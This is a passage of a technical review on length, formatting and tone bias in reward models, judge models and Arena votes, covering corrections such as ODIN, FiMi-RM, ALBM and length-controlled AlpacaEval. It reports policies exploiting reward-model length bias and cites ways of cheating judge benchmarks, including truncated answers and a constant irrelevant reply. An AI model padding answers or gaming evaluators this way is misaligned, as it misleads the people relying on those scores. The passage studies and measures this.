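*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compared people's choices with those of reward models and judge models on matched pairs of answers. It tested five features: length, list structure, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user). For each feature, a language model rewrote an answer to exaggerate the feature, then rewrote that version to tone the feature back down. Each pair consisted of these two rewrites, without the original, so that both answers had any traces of rewriting.

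They collected 100 pairs for each feature and took the majority choice of three people on each pair. They tested four open reward models, all trained on the same collection of preference data, and three judge models: Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

The models chose the wordier answer in 60.1% of cases and the one with a list in 89.5%. Across all five features, their choices conflicted with the human majority 39.4% of the time, compared with about 50% for random choices. Bharadwaj and colleagues also measured the correlation between an answer having more of a feature and being chosen. On these pairs, it averaged +0.36 for a strong reward model and −0.12 for people, so people slightly disfavoured the exaggerated features that the reward model favoured.

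Those averages combine five different features. Length was among the features where the judge models' preferences differed most from people's. For lists, reward models and people conflicted only about 15% of the time, so a reward model that favours lists may be reflecting its raters' preferences fairly well.

The wordy answers differed in more than length. In the example that Bharadwaj and colleagues give, a plain sentence on the benefits of exercise becomes a long one about "muscular fortification through resistance training" and lower cortisol levels. The long version adds new information, a recommended duration of 30 minutes a day, but it is badly written. A person could reject it for the style while a model chose it for the detail, so although the two do disagree, their disagreement isn't purely about length.

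### Taking length out of the reward

If reward models magnify the bias toward longer answers in the labels, developers can try to remove that bias before the policy learns from it. The simplest way is to balance the data. Suppose the preferred answer is 20 tokens longer in 300 pairs and 20 tokens shorter in 200. Singhal and colleagues would drop 100 of the 300 pairs, and balance every other difference in length the same way, so that length no longer predicts which answer is preferred.

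On WebGPT, balancing changed the correlation between length and reward from 0.72 to −0.13, but accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than chance. The reward model had learned very little about raters' preferences apart from length. (Balancing also discards training pairs, which may explain part of the loss.) On RLCD, the correlation only fell from 0.67 to 0.62. But on Stack, balancing produced a policy that wrote 148 tokens on average, fewer than before PPO, and judge models rated its answers better than those of standard PPO 57% of the time. Answers can therefore become both shorter and better when the data contains something besides length for the reward model to learn.

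Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, keep all the data and split the reward instead. Their reward model has two final layers, or heads, which give an answer two scores, one for quality and one for length. During training the sum of the scores has to predict the raters' choices, while an additional loss pushes the heads apart:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{length}} = \left|\rho(r^Q, \text{len})\right| - \rho(r^L, \text{len})$$

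Here ρ is the correlation within a batch of answers. The loss is lowest when the quality score r^Q has no correlation with length and the length score r^L has a perfect positive correlation with it. Developers then discard the length head and train the policy on the quality head.

Chen and colleagues compared policies at equal length because a judge model biased toward length might score a shorter policy lower. In their tests, a stronger drift penalty stopped answers from growing but lowered the win score. Subtracting a fixed amount of reward for every token helped more, though not as much as the two heads.

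ODIN removes only a straight-line relationship between length and reward. Zhao and colleagues suspected that the real relationship was curved, and designed FiMi-RM to learn its shape. They first train an ordinary reward model, which still has the length bias. They then train a very small network to predict an answer's reward from its length alone. Next, they continue to train the reward model on the raters' choices while penalising any correlation between its scores and the small network's predictions. Training alternates between the two, so the small network can detect whatever length bias remains.

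In the curve it found, reward rose almost linearly with length up to about 100 tokens, then more slowly and with some fluctuation between 100 and 200. Beyond 200 tokens, there was no visible relationship. A reward model like this one strongly rewards a policy for expanding a sentence into a paragraph, but doesn't generally reward it for expanding one page into three. The curve comes from short dialogues, though, so reward could level off at a different length in a model trained on longer answers.

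FiMi-RM also reports how removing the effect of length changed the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter reward model. Accuracy fell from 80.1% to 71.2% on pairs where raters had preferred the longer answer, and rose from 58.7% to 67.4% on pairs where they had preferred the shorter one. The two changes were about the same size, but the first group was larger, so overall accuracy fell from 70.8% to 69.0%.

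This drop is hard to interpret because accuracy here means agreement with the raters. A reward model that ignored length would lose accuracy if the raters had good reasons for choosing longer answers, but also if they sometimes chose one for no good reason and the model was right to disagree. Zhao and colleagues leave open whether people's preferences are independent of length, because raters often value a thorough explanation and users sometimes ask for one.

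### Teaching by altered pairs

Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, try to separate length from content by having a language model rewrite answers in two ways. One set of rewrites keeps the meaning but changes the length, for instance by adding filler or cutting repetition. The other set keeps the length but makes the content worse, for instance by removing details or replacing correct information.

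The first set is used to diagnose length bias. Suppose a reward model prefers a long answer A to a short answer B. If it switches to B when A is shortened to B's length but keeps its meaning, the original choice probably depended on length. Kim and colleagues call a pair biased when more than half of such tests reverse the choice, which happened in 47% of about 50,000 pairs. They selected only pairs in which the preferred answer was longer, so the figure doesn't apply to preference data in general.

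Kim and colleagues then train the reward model to prefer B to the shortened A, and to prefer A to the version of A with worse content. The correction depends on shortening A without changing its meaning, so they filter the rewrites with a classifier, but no person confirms that B is the better answer in each new pair.

To test the result, they used comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two models' answers, and picked out those in which people had preferred a clearly shorter answer. The original reward model chose the shorter answer only 24.9% of the time, far below chance, and the retrained one 49.3%. The retrained model no longer favored longer answers, but its accuracy on these pairs was still no better than chance. Both were weak models, with 3 billion parameters and accuracy near 50% on RewardBench, a general test of reward models. Even so, the policy trained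 with the new reward model wrote answers 45% shorter, and its win rate against a stronger chatbot was 32.6% instead of 28.5%.

Bharadwaj and colleagues tried a related method on their own reward models. They added an unwanted feature to the rejected answer in a pair and trained the model to keep rejecting that answer. The average rate of conflict with human preferences fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, but for length it fell by only 3.4 points. For lists it rose from 12.6% to 17.3%, because the original models had favored lists about as much as people did and the correction went too far.

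### Letting the question decide

In *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) start from the problem of overcorrection. They argue that people want long answers to some questions and short ones to others. They suggest that a request to explain something as if to a five-year-old calls for some length, but someone who asks what gives garlic its spice wants a short answer.

Their method, ALBM, has a quality head and a length head like ODIN's, but keeps both. A third head reads the prompt and decides how much the length score should count. In simplified notation, the total is

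$$r(x,y) = r^Q(x,y) + w(x)\, r^L(x,y)$$

where *w*(*x*) is the weight for prompt *x*. If *w* is near zero, length barely affects the score. A larger *w* lets a longer answer earn more.

On WebGPT data, ALBM raised accuracy from 62.2% to 63.2%, while both balancing and ODIN lowered it. Compared with the ordinary reward model, ALBM's failure rate rose from 19% to 30% on pairs that Bu and colleagues classed as length-sensitive, but fell from 64% to 47% on the others. When GPT-4o compared the resulting policy with one trained on the ordinary reward model, ALBM's policy won 37% of comparisons and lost 28%, with the rest tied. ODIN's won 28% and lost 31%.

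The table compares each method with an ordinary reward model in the same experiment. The lengths in the rows from Zhao and colleagues come from choosing the best of eight answers, and the other lengths come from PPO.

| Method | Tested by | Accuracy measured on | Accuracy | Change in answer length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing | Singhal and colleagues | Stack | 70.0% to 61.9% | −42% |
| Balancing | Bu and colleagues | WebGPT | 62.2% to 59.1% | −52% |
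| ODIN | Bu and colleagues | WebGPT | 62.2% to 57.9% | −21% |
| ODIN | Zhao and colleagues | Anthropic dialogues | 70.8% to 70.3% | −28% |
| ODIN | Kim and colleagues | RewardBench | 48.6% to 49.6% | −50% |
| FiMi-RM | Zhao and colleagues | Anthropic dialogues | 70.8% to 69.0% | −14% |
| Altered pairs | Kim and colleagues | RewardBench | 48.6% to 50.6% | −45% |
| ALBM | Bu and colleagues | WebGPT | 62.2% to 63.2% | −13% |

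The three tests of ODIN come from researchers proposing a rival method, and they differ so much that the data and the base model clearly matter as much as the technique. Still, every method shortened the answers, and several did so without lowering a judge model's ratings. Much of the added length was therefore unnecessary for a good rating. ALBM's result suggests that some of it was useful, although one percentage point of accuracy on noisy data is weak evidence. In preliminary experiments, Bu and colleagues found no exploitation of length at all with some combinations of model and data.

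### Growth that owes nothing to raters

Some growth in length may come from the algorithm rather than the reward. The two are hard to tell apart in direct preference optimization (DPO), which has no separate reward model. Singhal and colleagues found that DPO lengthened answers from 100 to 164 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 248 on Stack and from 59 to 68 on RLCD. Bu and colleagues cite 2024 work by Park and colleagues that identified the problem in DPO.

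The form of DPO's loss suggests how the algorithm could contribute. In place of a reward score it uses

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \beta \sum_{t} \log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

where π is the policy in training and π_ref the model it started from. The sum has one term for each token of the answer. If training raises every term by 0.01, the sum rises by 2 for a 200-token answer but by only 0.5 for a 50-token one. A long preferred answer therefore offers an easy way to widen the gap to the rejected answer. But a long rejected answer offers an equally easy way to widen it, by lowering its terms. If neither kind were more common, the two effects would tend to offset each other. On this account the algorithm magnifies a lean in the labels and doesn't create one.

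Zhao and colleagues relabeled the same pairs with different reward models and then ran DPO on each version. Answers averaged 180 tokens with labels from the ordinary reward model and 140 with labels from FiMi-RM. The algorithm was the same both times, so the difference must have come from the labels.

GRPO can make reasoning models' answers longer without any preference for length. It samples several answers to the same prompt and gives each an advantage A, which is positive if the answer's reward is above the group's average and negative if it is below. The original loss divides each answer's contribution by its number of tokens, len(y), so each token gets a weight of A/len(y).

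For wrong answers, the result resembles the PPO effect described in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*. If two wrong answers to a mathematics problem each have an advantage of −1, dividing by answer length gives a penalty of 0.005 per token in a 200-token answer and 0.001 in a 1,000-token one, so wrong answers can get longer over time. Among correct answers, the shorter one gets more encouragement per token, which favors short answers. The overall change in length depends on the relative strength of these two effects. *RL in Name Only?* attributes longer answers to this kind of length scaling. Dividing by the same constant for every answer would remove the difference.

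Such growth isn't overjustification, because the extra text doesn't affect the evaluator's rating. In the mathematics example, a program can evaluate answers by comparing the final result with an answer key. If correctness is all that counts, the program rates every answer at its true value, so E+ and E− are both zero from the start, and E− can't fall however long the answers become. Longer answers may waste time and money, which lowers J if J accounts for that waste, but a lower J satisfies only half the definition.

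The definition of overjustification does not specify a cause, so it could formally include text that an algorithm added by accident. Such text would count if it happened to show a reader good work that the reader would otherwise have underrated, but still was not worth adding. The theory, however, attributes overjustification to the higher ratings that visible work receives, and this text would have appeared without them. Researchers can test whether an increase in length is accidental in this way by keeping the reward the same and changing only how the loss treats length. If the extra text disappears, the ratings were not sustaining it.

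## Length-controlled win rates with a language model as judge

Researchers tested most of these remedies with judge models, which may themselves favour longer answers. Chen and colleagues could compare policies at equal length, but a public leaderboard has to accept answers of any length. AlpacaEval, a widely used leaderboard that uses a judge model, therefore estimates what each win rate would have been if the answers compared were equally long.

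AlpacaEval grew out of *AlpacaFarm*. Its 805 instructions resemble what people typed into a public demo of Alpaca, an early open chatbot. The model under test and a baseline model both answer each instruction, and a judge model gives the probability that the tested model's answer is better. The average of these probabilities is the win rate. GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI released in November 2023, served as both baseline and judge.

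AlpacaEval's developers randomised the order in which the judge saw the answers, but at first they did not correct for length, because people had shown biases similar to the judge's in the data the developers analysed. Once AlpacaEval became a leaderboard, it turned out that models could raise their scores by exploiting such biases. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) added a correction for length.

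### From a raw to a corrected win rate

The correction uses logistic regression, which adds up several terms and converts the total into a probability. The curve is the same as in the Bradley–Terry formula, written here as σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ). For a tested model *m*, a baseline *b* and an instruction *x*, the probability that the judge prefers *m*'s answer is

$$\sigma\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m - \theta_b}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{\phi_{m,b}\,\tanh\!\Big(\frac{\text{len}(z_m) - \text{len}(z_b)}{s}\Big)}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{(\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{instruction}}\Big)$$

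where z_m and z_b are the two answers and *s* is the standard deviation of the length differences.

The model term is the tested model's general advantage over the baseline. The length term depends on how much longer the model's answer is than the baseline's. The function tanh levels off at 1 and −1, so a fifth extra paragraph adds less than the first. The coefficient φ measures the strength of the length effect and can differ from model to model. In the instruction term, γ is how hard an instruction is for the baseline, and the ψ values allow a model to do relatively better or worse on hard instructions. This term is included to make the other estimates more precise by explaining some of the variation between instructions, not to correct a bias.

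Dubois and colleagues estimate the difficulties γ once, from all models on the leaderboard, and then fit the remaining parameters for each model separately. Adding a model therefore doesn't change the existing scores. To get the length-controlled win rate, they set the length term to zero and average the resulting probabilities over the 805 instructions.

Suppose the model term is 0.2, φ is 0.8, the instruction term is zero and the answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. Since tanh(1) is about 0.76, the length term is 0.61 and the total is 0.81, for a win probability of 69%. Without the length term, the total is 0.2 and the probability is 55%. Length therefore accounts for 14 of the 19 points above 50%. If the answer were three standard deviations longer, the uncorrected probability would rise only to 73%.

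The length-controlled win rate keeps two properties of an ordinary win rate. A baseline compared with itself scores 50%, and swapping the two models changes a score of 55% to 45%. Most simpler corrections, such as dividing the win rate by length, lose these properties.

### Telling models to write more or less

If the correction works, telling a model to be wordy should change its score little. Dubois and colleagues gave six models from 2023 an extra instruction, either to answer in as much detail as possible or to be as concise as possible without leaving out necessary information. The table gives each raw win rate, followed by the length-controlled one.

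| Model | Concise | Standard | Verbose |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 → 41.9 | 50.0 → 50.0 | 64.3 → 51.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 → 23.0 | 18.3 → 23.7 | 24.6 → 23.2 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 → 21.6 | 15.8 → 30.2 | 23.2 → 33.8 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 → 18.2 | 15.7 → 25.3 | 24.4 → 30.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4 → 15.8 | 9.2 → 19.3 | 12.8 → 22.0 |
| Alpaca 7B | 2.0 → 4.5 | 2.6 → 5.9 | 2.9 → 6.8 |

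Before the length correction, adding one sentence to the prompt raised GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against its own ordinary answers from 50% to 64.3%. The correction reduced this gain from 14.3 points to 1.6 and eliminated Mixtral's gain of 6.3 points. But 5.0 points of Claude 2.1's 8.7-point gain remained, as did 2.7 points of GPT-3.5 Turbo's 3.6-point gain.

Concise answers still scored lower than standard ones for every model after the correction. GPT-4 Turbo's concise answers reached 41.9%, up from 22.9% before the correction but short of 50%. For the June 2023 version of GPT-4, concise answers scored 6.4 points lower before the correction and 8.6 points lower after it. But the correction also nearly doubled that model's standard score, so the loss as a share of that score fell from about 40% to under 30%.

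The difference that remains after the correction could be a real difference in quality. Claude 2.1 may have organised its answers better or explained them more carefully when asked for detail, and a concise answer may have left out something useful. The regression may also have missed part of the length bias, since it assumes the same curve for every model. The win rates alone don't show how much of the remaining difference comes from quality and how much from length bias.

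### Agreement with people's votes

Dubois and colleagues also compared AlpacaEval's ranking of models with the ranking from people's votes in Chatbot Arena, using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical. Across 38 models, length control raised the correlation from 0.94 to 0.98. A bootstrap test, which repeats the comparison on resampled data, gave a p-value of 0.07, so the improvement narrowly misses the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance.

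Models with short answers gained most. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 wrote about 1,140 characters per answer, compared with 2,049 for the baseline, and climbed 20 places. An open model based on Mistral that wrote 2,616 characters fell eight places. The largest drops were among open models trained with RLHF. Dubois and colleagues say this would fit with developers of open models exploiting the judge's length bias, since AlpacaEval was an obvious score to optimise.

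The Arena votes had no correction for length. If voters had favoured long answers as strongly as the judge did, correcting only the judge's verdicts should have moved the two rankings apart. They moved closer, which suggests that length raised a model's standing more with GPT-4 Turbo than with Arena voters. Voters may still have had some length bias. Dubois and colleagues call the Arena a "silver standard" because its users may judge by surface features and miss qualities that are harder to check, such as factual accuracy.

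A rank correlation across 38 models is also a coarse measure. It depends on which models are on the leaderboard, and several of these had probably been optimised for a similar judge. The Arena's users ask their own questions, which may call for longer or shorter answers than AlpacaEval's 805 questions do.

### When longer answers deserve to win

Length control treats the whole effect of length as bias. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) object in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* that length affects the verdict mainly because longer answers contain more information. When they repeated each GPT-4 Turbo answer three times, the repeated version had a win rate below 50% against the original. Answers full of broad, unrelated details also lost, which suggests that the judge was not rewarding length alone.

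They then asked people to compare GPT-4 Turbo's answers under three prompts with its ordinary ones, and compared the results with the judge's. The third prompt asked for answers that were detailed, relevant and logical.

| Prompt | People | Judge, raw | Judge, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% |
| Detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% |
| Detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7% | 70.2% | 49.4% |

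The raw win rates were within about five points of those from human judges, while the length-controlled ones were off by 7 to 24 points. People preferred the answers from the third prompt two-thirds of the time, but length control made those answers look no better than ordinary ones. Hu and colleagues conclude that correcting for length afterwards is unreliable.

Their comparison can't show whether the correction removed merit or bias, because people's choices may be biased too. If people overvalue long answers, accurately corrected results should differ from their choices. But the table weakens the idea that GPT-4 Turbo generally favored length more than people did. Going from concise to detailed answers raised the win rate by 51 points when people judged and by 50 when GPT-4 Turbo did.

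This need not contradict the Arena result, because the two comparisons vary different things. Hu and colleagues varied the length of one model's answers, so the longer ones probably contained more detail. On the leaderboard, long answers often came from weaker models, some of which may have been trained to please a judge. A judge could respond to detail much as people do and still overrate such models.

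In one example, the task was to decide whether a tweet calling someone an idiot was offensive. GPT-4 Turbo, acting as the judge, preferred an answer of more than 500 words to a much shorter one, while people preferred the shorter one. When both answers were over 500 words, people and the judge agreed.

Hu and colleagues propose controlling for length by comparing each answer with a reference answer of similar length. They had GPT-4 Turbo write the references in five bands, from 0–200 words up to 800–1,000. With these references, the judge's win rates differed from people's by only about one point. People chose concise answers 29.6% of the time against references of similar length, compared with 10.8% against ordinary ones, so much of the concise answers' disadvantage with people came from being compared with longer answers.

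This method compares real answers, whereas the regression predicts results for hypothetical ones. But a model that has to meet a word count may write a worse answer than it otherwise would, which makes the reference too easy to beat.

Hu and colleagues also retested Tülu 2, a family of open models, before and after DPO, using references of matched length. The training had lengthened the average answer by about 80 words.

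| Size of model | Gain from DPO, ordinary reference | Gain from DPO, matched length |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 4.7 points | 3.2 points |
| 13 billion parameters | 6.5 points | 5.1 points |
| 70 billion parameters | 8.3 points | 7.0 points |

Between two-thirds and five-sixths of the gain remained after controlling for length, so preference training improved something besides length in these models, at least by the judge's ratings. The results aren't fully comparable, because the judge may have scored the longer answers against different references.

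### What the length coefficient measures

If we treat the judge model as the evaluator, its ratings correspond to the observed return J_obs, and a positive φ means J_obs rises with length. But J_obs equals J + E+ − E−, and the regression has data only on this total, not on the separate terms.

Suppose extra text raises J_obs by one point. The text may make the answer one point better. It may add no value but lead the judge to overrate the answer by one point. Or it may lower the answer's value by one point while reducing the judge's underestimate by two points, which is overjustification. Length control removes the one-point gain in all three cases, so it rates the long and short answers equally. This is correct when the extra text adds no value. It underrates the long answer when the text is useful, and overrates it under overjustification, where the long answer is worth one point less than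 the short one.

The coefficient would also be positive for a judge that chose longer answers out of mere habit, with J_obs unchanged.

The correction can therefore show how much a judge's ratings depend on length, but determining whether that dependence is a mistake takes separate evidence. Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that the correction assumes people want to compare models as if their answers were equally long. But someone choosing a chatbot will receive its answers at their actual length, and may care how long they take to read.

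### Uniformly long answers, truncation and nonsense

To separate length from quality, the regression needs both long and short answers from the same model, a requirement called positivity in causal inference. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (D'Oosterlinck, Xu et al., 2024) points out that AlpacaEval doesn't check that this requirement is met.

If a model's answers are all so much longer than the baseline's that the tanh is always close to 1, the data can't separate the model term from the effect of length. For example, if the judge prefers the model's answers 73% of the time, the two terms must add up to about 1.0. A model term of 0.2 and a length coefficient of 0.8 would fit, giving a length-controlled win rate of 55%. A model term of 1.0 and no length effect would fit equally well, giving 73%.

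D'Oosterlinck and colleagues suspect this happened in one of their experiments. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on answers from a stronger model. Its length-controlled win rate rose by 7.0 points, while its answers grew by 1,883 characters on average. Another version's win rate rose by only 5.1 points and its answers grew by only 520 characters, yet it improved much more on MixEval-Hard, a test with known correct answers. The mismatch might have other causes, since the two tests use different questions. As a remedy, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues suggest prompting a model for longer or shorter answers when its own answers don't vary enough in length.

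Developers could also exploit the correction. Dubois and colleagues tested this by cutting most of GPT-4's answers down to a few characters. They left intact only those that were clearly better than the baseline's and about as long. The truncated answers lost, but the regression attributed the losses to their length and predicted that the model would do well at equal length. The correction raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%.

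A penalty on large values of φ limits this by making the regression attribute poor results to the model term first and to length only afterwards. With the penalty, the attack yielded a length-controlled win rate of 12.2%, still 8.5 points above the raw win rate. Ordinary models' scores hardly changed. In principle, though, a model whose answers are uniformly long could keep some of the advantage it got from length, because the penalty shifts credit to the model term when the data can't distinguish it from the length term.

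Dubois and colleagues tested two other corrections. The length-balanced win rate gives equal weight to cases where the model's answer is longer than the baseline's and cases where it is shorter. The length-normalised win rate divides the raw win rate by a function of the average length difference.

| Measure | Rank correlation with the Arena | Variation between concise, standard and verbose prompts | Points gained by truncation |
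|---|---|---|---|
| Raw win rate | 0.94 | 26% | 0.0 |
| Length-controlled | 0.98 | 10% | 8.5 |
| Length-normalised | 0.96 | 15% | 3.6 |
| Length-balanced | 0.95 | 15% | 40.8 |

The regression did best on two of the three criteria. Normalising was harder to exploit, so someone worried mainly about cheating might prefer it.

A high win rate, whether raw or length-controlled, doesn't guarantee good answers. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) gave the same text, unrelated to the questions, as every answer and reached a length-controlled win rate of 86.5%. The raw win rate was 76.9%, and the length correction raised it because the text was short.

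### Judge models of 2025 and 2026

All these results depend on GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, and judge models have changed since. Whether newer judges still favour length depends on how researchers measure that preference.

Five models judged the 50 padded pairs of *Judging the Judges* between April and June 2025. The expanded answers averaged 178 words, compared with 64 for the originals. The score is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the longer answer minus the share in which it chose the shorter one, so an unbiased judge would score about zero. For the second column of results, the prompt required step-by-step analysis before the verdict. For the third, the judge also received a scoring guide and saw each pair in both orders.

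| Judge | Simple prompt | Step-by-step prompt | Combined prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | +0.56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | +0.36 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | +0.28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.14 |

With the simple prompt, three of the five judges favoured the longer answer. Claude Sonnet 4's negative score is weak evidence that it prefers shorter answers, because with only 50 pairs chance can shift a score by 0.1 or more, and its score was positive with the other prompts. In 16 of the pairs, the answer meant to be expanded was shorter than the original. The scoring uses actual length, so in those pairs the original counted as the longer answer.

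All five judges could recognise when extra length was useful. In each of the 25 truncated pairs, one answer was cut to about 40% of its original length, and each judge chose the complete answer at least 88% of the time.

More elaborate prompts made GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 lean towards longer answers. For Claude Sonnet 4, the step-by-step prompt also raised agreement with human votes on a separate set of comparisons from 58% to 65%, so the same prompt can increase both a judge's agreement with people and its preference for length.

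A larger study, *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026), reports almost no length bias. It tested 21 judges in March and April 2026, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 2,391 comparisons from MT-Bench, a collection of chatbot answers with expert votes. For each judge, the study correlated the difference in length between two answers with the verdict. The highest correlation was 0.0103, for GPT-4o-mini. With this many comparisons, chance alone typically produces correlations of around 0.02, so none of the 21 values is distinguishable from zero.

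The two studies found different results for the same models. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored +0.40 on the padded pairs but had a correlation of 0.0025 on MT-Bench. Llama 3.3 70B scored +0.44 on the padded pairs and had a correlation of 0.0011 on MT-Bench. One reason may be that the MT-Bench answers come from different models and often differ clearly in quality, so length affects the verdict less.

*AudioJudge (2025)*, a study of models that judge spoken answers, supports this explanation. In pairs that people had rated as ties, every judge preferred the longer answer. Yet one of the judges, GPT-4o-Audio, ranked the models much as people did, with a correlation above 0.9. Ties made up only about a fifth of the data, and the bias didn't favour particular models.

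Close pairs probably don't explain the whole discrepancy. In the MT-Bench sample that *Judging the Judges* used, people called 24% of the pairs a tie. If Gemini 2.5 Pro favoured length by 0.40 in those pairs and ignored it in all others, the overall correlation should still be a little under 0.1. Either the preference for padded answers doesn't carry over to ordinary ones, or something on MT-Bench offsets it. For example, a judge that prefers long answers could still have a correlation near zero if those answers were slightly worse.

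Norman and colleagues suggest that judges have become much less sensitive to length over two generations of models, but their data doesn't show a decline. The older judges in their study, such as GPT-4o and Mixtral 8x22B from 2024, also had correlations near zero, and they did not retest the judge from the original AlpacaEval. They compare their correlations with results from earlier studies that measured the bias differently. They also used a single prompt and switched off the built-in reasoning of models such as GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. That could matter, given how the step-by-step prompt affected GPT-4o. They caution against treating the bias as solved.

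The evidence better supports the view that length bias varies between judges and prompts. Some 2025 judges clearly favoured padded answers, and there is no firm evidence that any consistently preferred short ones. Testing the 2026 judges on padded pairs, with reasoning switched on, would show whether the low correlations mean the bias has gone.

Formatting had a larger effect than length on most of the judges in *Judging the Judges*. Each judge compared two versions of the same content, one in plain prose and one with headings, lists and bold text. On the same scale, the preference for the formatted version was +0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, +0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, +0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4 and +0.40 for Llama 3.3. GPT-4o was close to neutral at +0.10. The preference was strongest for mathematics and factual questions and weakest for creative writing. On 30 of these pairs, two human readers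 chose the formatted version 57% of the time, while every judge except GPT-4o chose it at least 73% of the time.

Setting the length term to zero does not correct for this preference. Dubois and colleagues note that the same regression could include other features, such as the presence of lists. Style control applies that idea to human votes in Chatbot Arena.

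## Length and formatting in people's votes

In Chatbot Arena (now Arena), users vote on two answers to their own question without knowing which models wrote them. They know why they asked it, whereas a judge model or a rater paid to assess a stranger's question can only infer its purpose. That makes voters a closer match for the evaluator in Lang and colleagues' theory, where the evaluator's own values define the true return J.

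LMSYS, the research group that ran Arena in its early years, ranked models by fitting the Bradley–Terry formula to these votes. In 2024, GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, shared sixth place with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, although many people's experience suggested that Claude was better. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) examined whether length and formatting could explain this ranking.

### Adding style to the vote regression

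Style control adds four differences between the two answers to the regression: the number of tokens, headers, bold elements and lists. The probability that model A's answer beats model B's becomes

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\Big(\beta_A - \beta_B + \sum_k \gamma_k z_k\Big), \qquad z_k \propto \frac{f_k(A) - f_k(B)}{f_k(A) + f_k(B)}$$

Here β is a model's strength, f_k is the amount of feature *k* in an answer, and γ_k measures how strongly that feature is associated with winning. The style-controlled ranking uses only β.

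Dividing by the sum makes each difference relative to the pair's total. The length difference is 20/1,020, or about 0.02, for answers of 500 and 520 tokens, but 20/60, or about 0.33, for answers of 20 and 40 tokens. LMSYS then normalises the values so that it can compare the coefficients of different features.

The regression can separate the effect of length from a model's strength because the same models meet on many questions. If a model wins more often on the questions where it writes more than its opponent, the coefficient for length goes up. If it wins equally often whatever the lengths, the regression attributes its wins to its strength, β. AlpacaEval's correction estimates a length effect for each model separately, but Arena estimates one for all models together. A model whose answers are always long is therefore less of a problem for Arena, because the length effect can be estimated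 from the other models' answers. Using a single estimate assumes, however, that length helps every model equally on every kind of question.

The coefficient for length was 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. If the normalised features are measured in standard deviations, an answer one standard deviation longer than its opponent would win 56% of votes between equally strong models, and an answer with one standard deviation more lists would win about 51%. LMSYS called length the dominant factor and formatting a second-order effect.

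When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111 and the one for bold text to 0.056. Longer answers usually contain more lists, so much of the apparent preference for lists may be a preference for length, or for something else that long answers contain. When LMSYS left out formatting instead, the coefficient for length rose only from 0.249 to 0.267.

The table shows how some models' ranks changed under each kind of control.

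| Model | No control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

The two small models fell in the rankings, and two Claude models rose. Llama 3.1 405B stayed sixth overall and rose only from fourth to third on hard prompts, although LMSYS wrote that it rose substantially.

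For some models, formatting mattered more than the small coefficients suggest. Controlling for formatting alone raised Claude 3 Opus eight places in the ranking, while controlling for length alone raised it two. Its answers presumably had less formatting than its competitors' but were not much shorter. The models in the middle of the ranking also had very similar scores, so a small correction could move one of them past several others.

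LMSYS warns that the analysis is observational. A step-by-step explanation, for example, makes the answer to a reasoning question longer and may also make it better. If a model writes such explanations on the questions where they help, the regression attributes to length some votes that people cast because of the reasoning, and style control leaves those votes out of the model's score. LMSYS planned randomised trials of length and formatting to address this, but Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, which begins in July 2025, lists none.

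### Tone, emojis and Arena's current practice

*Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues, April 2025) added the number of emojis and the tone of the answer to Arena's regression. Gemini 2.0 Flash sorted the answers into five tones, from very negative to very positive. The table compares the coefficients with those from 2024.

| Feature | August 2024 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 0.238 |
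| Headers | 0.024 | 0.029 |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.020 |
| Bold text | 0.019 | 0.014 |
| Emojis | – | −0.004 |
| Very positive tone | – | 0.029 |
| Positive tone | – | 0.015 |
| Neutral tone | – | −0.026 |
| Negative tone | – | −0.043 |
| Very negative tone | – | −0.003 |

The effect of length had hardly changed in eight months, although the ranking included new models. Emojis made almost no difference once the regression included tone and formatting. Voters liked cheerful answers more than neutral ones. When Chen, Chiang and colleagues left length and formatting out of the regression, the coefficient for a very positive tone rose to 0.042, so cheerful answers probably also tended to be longer or more heavily formatted.

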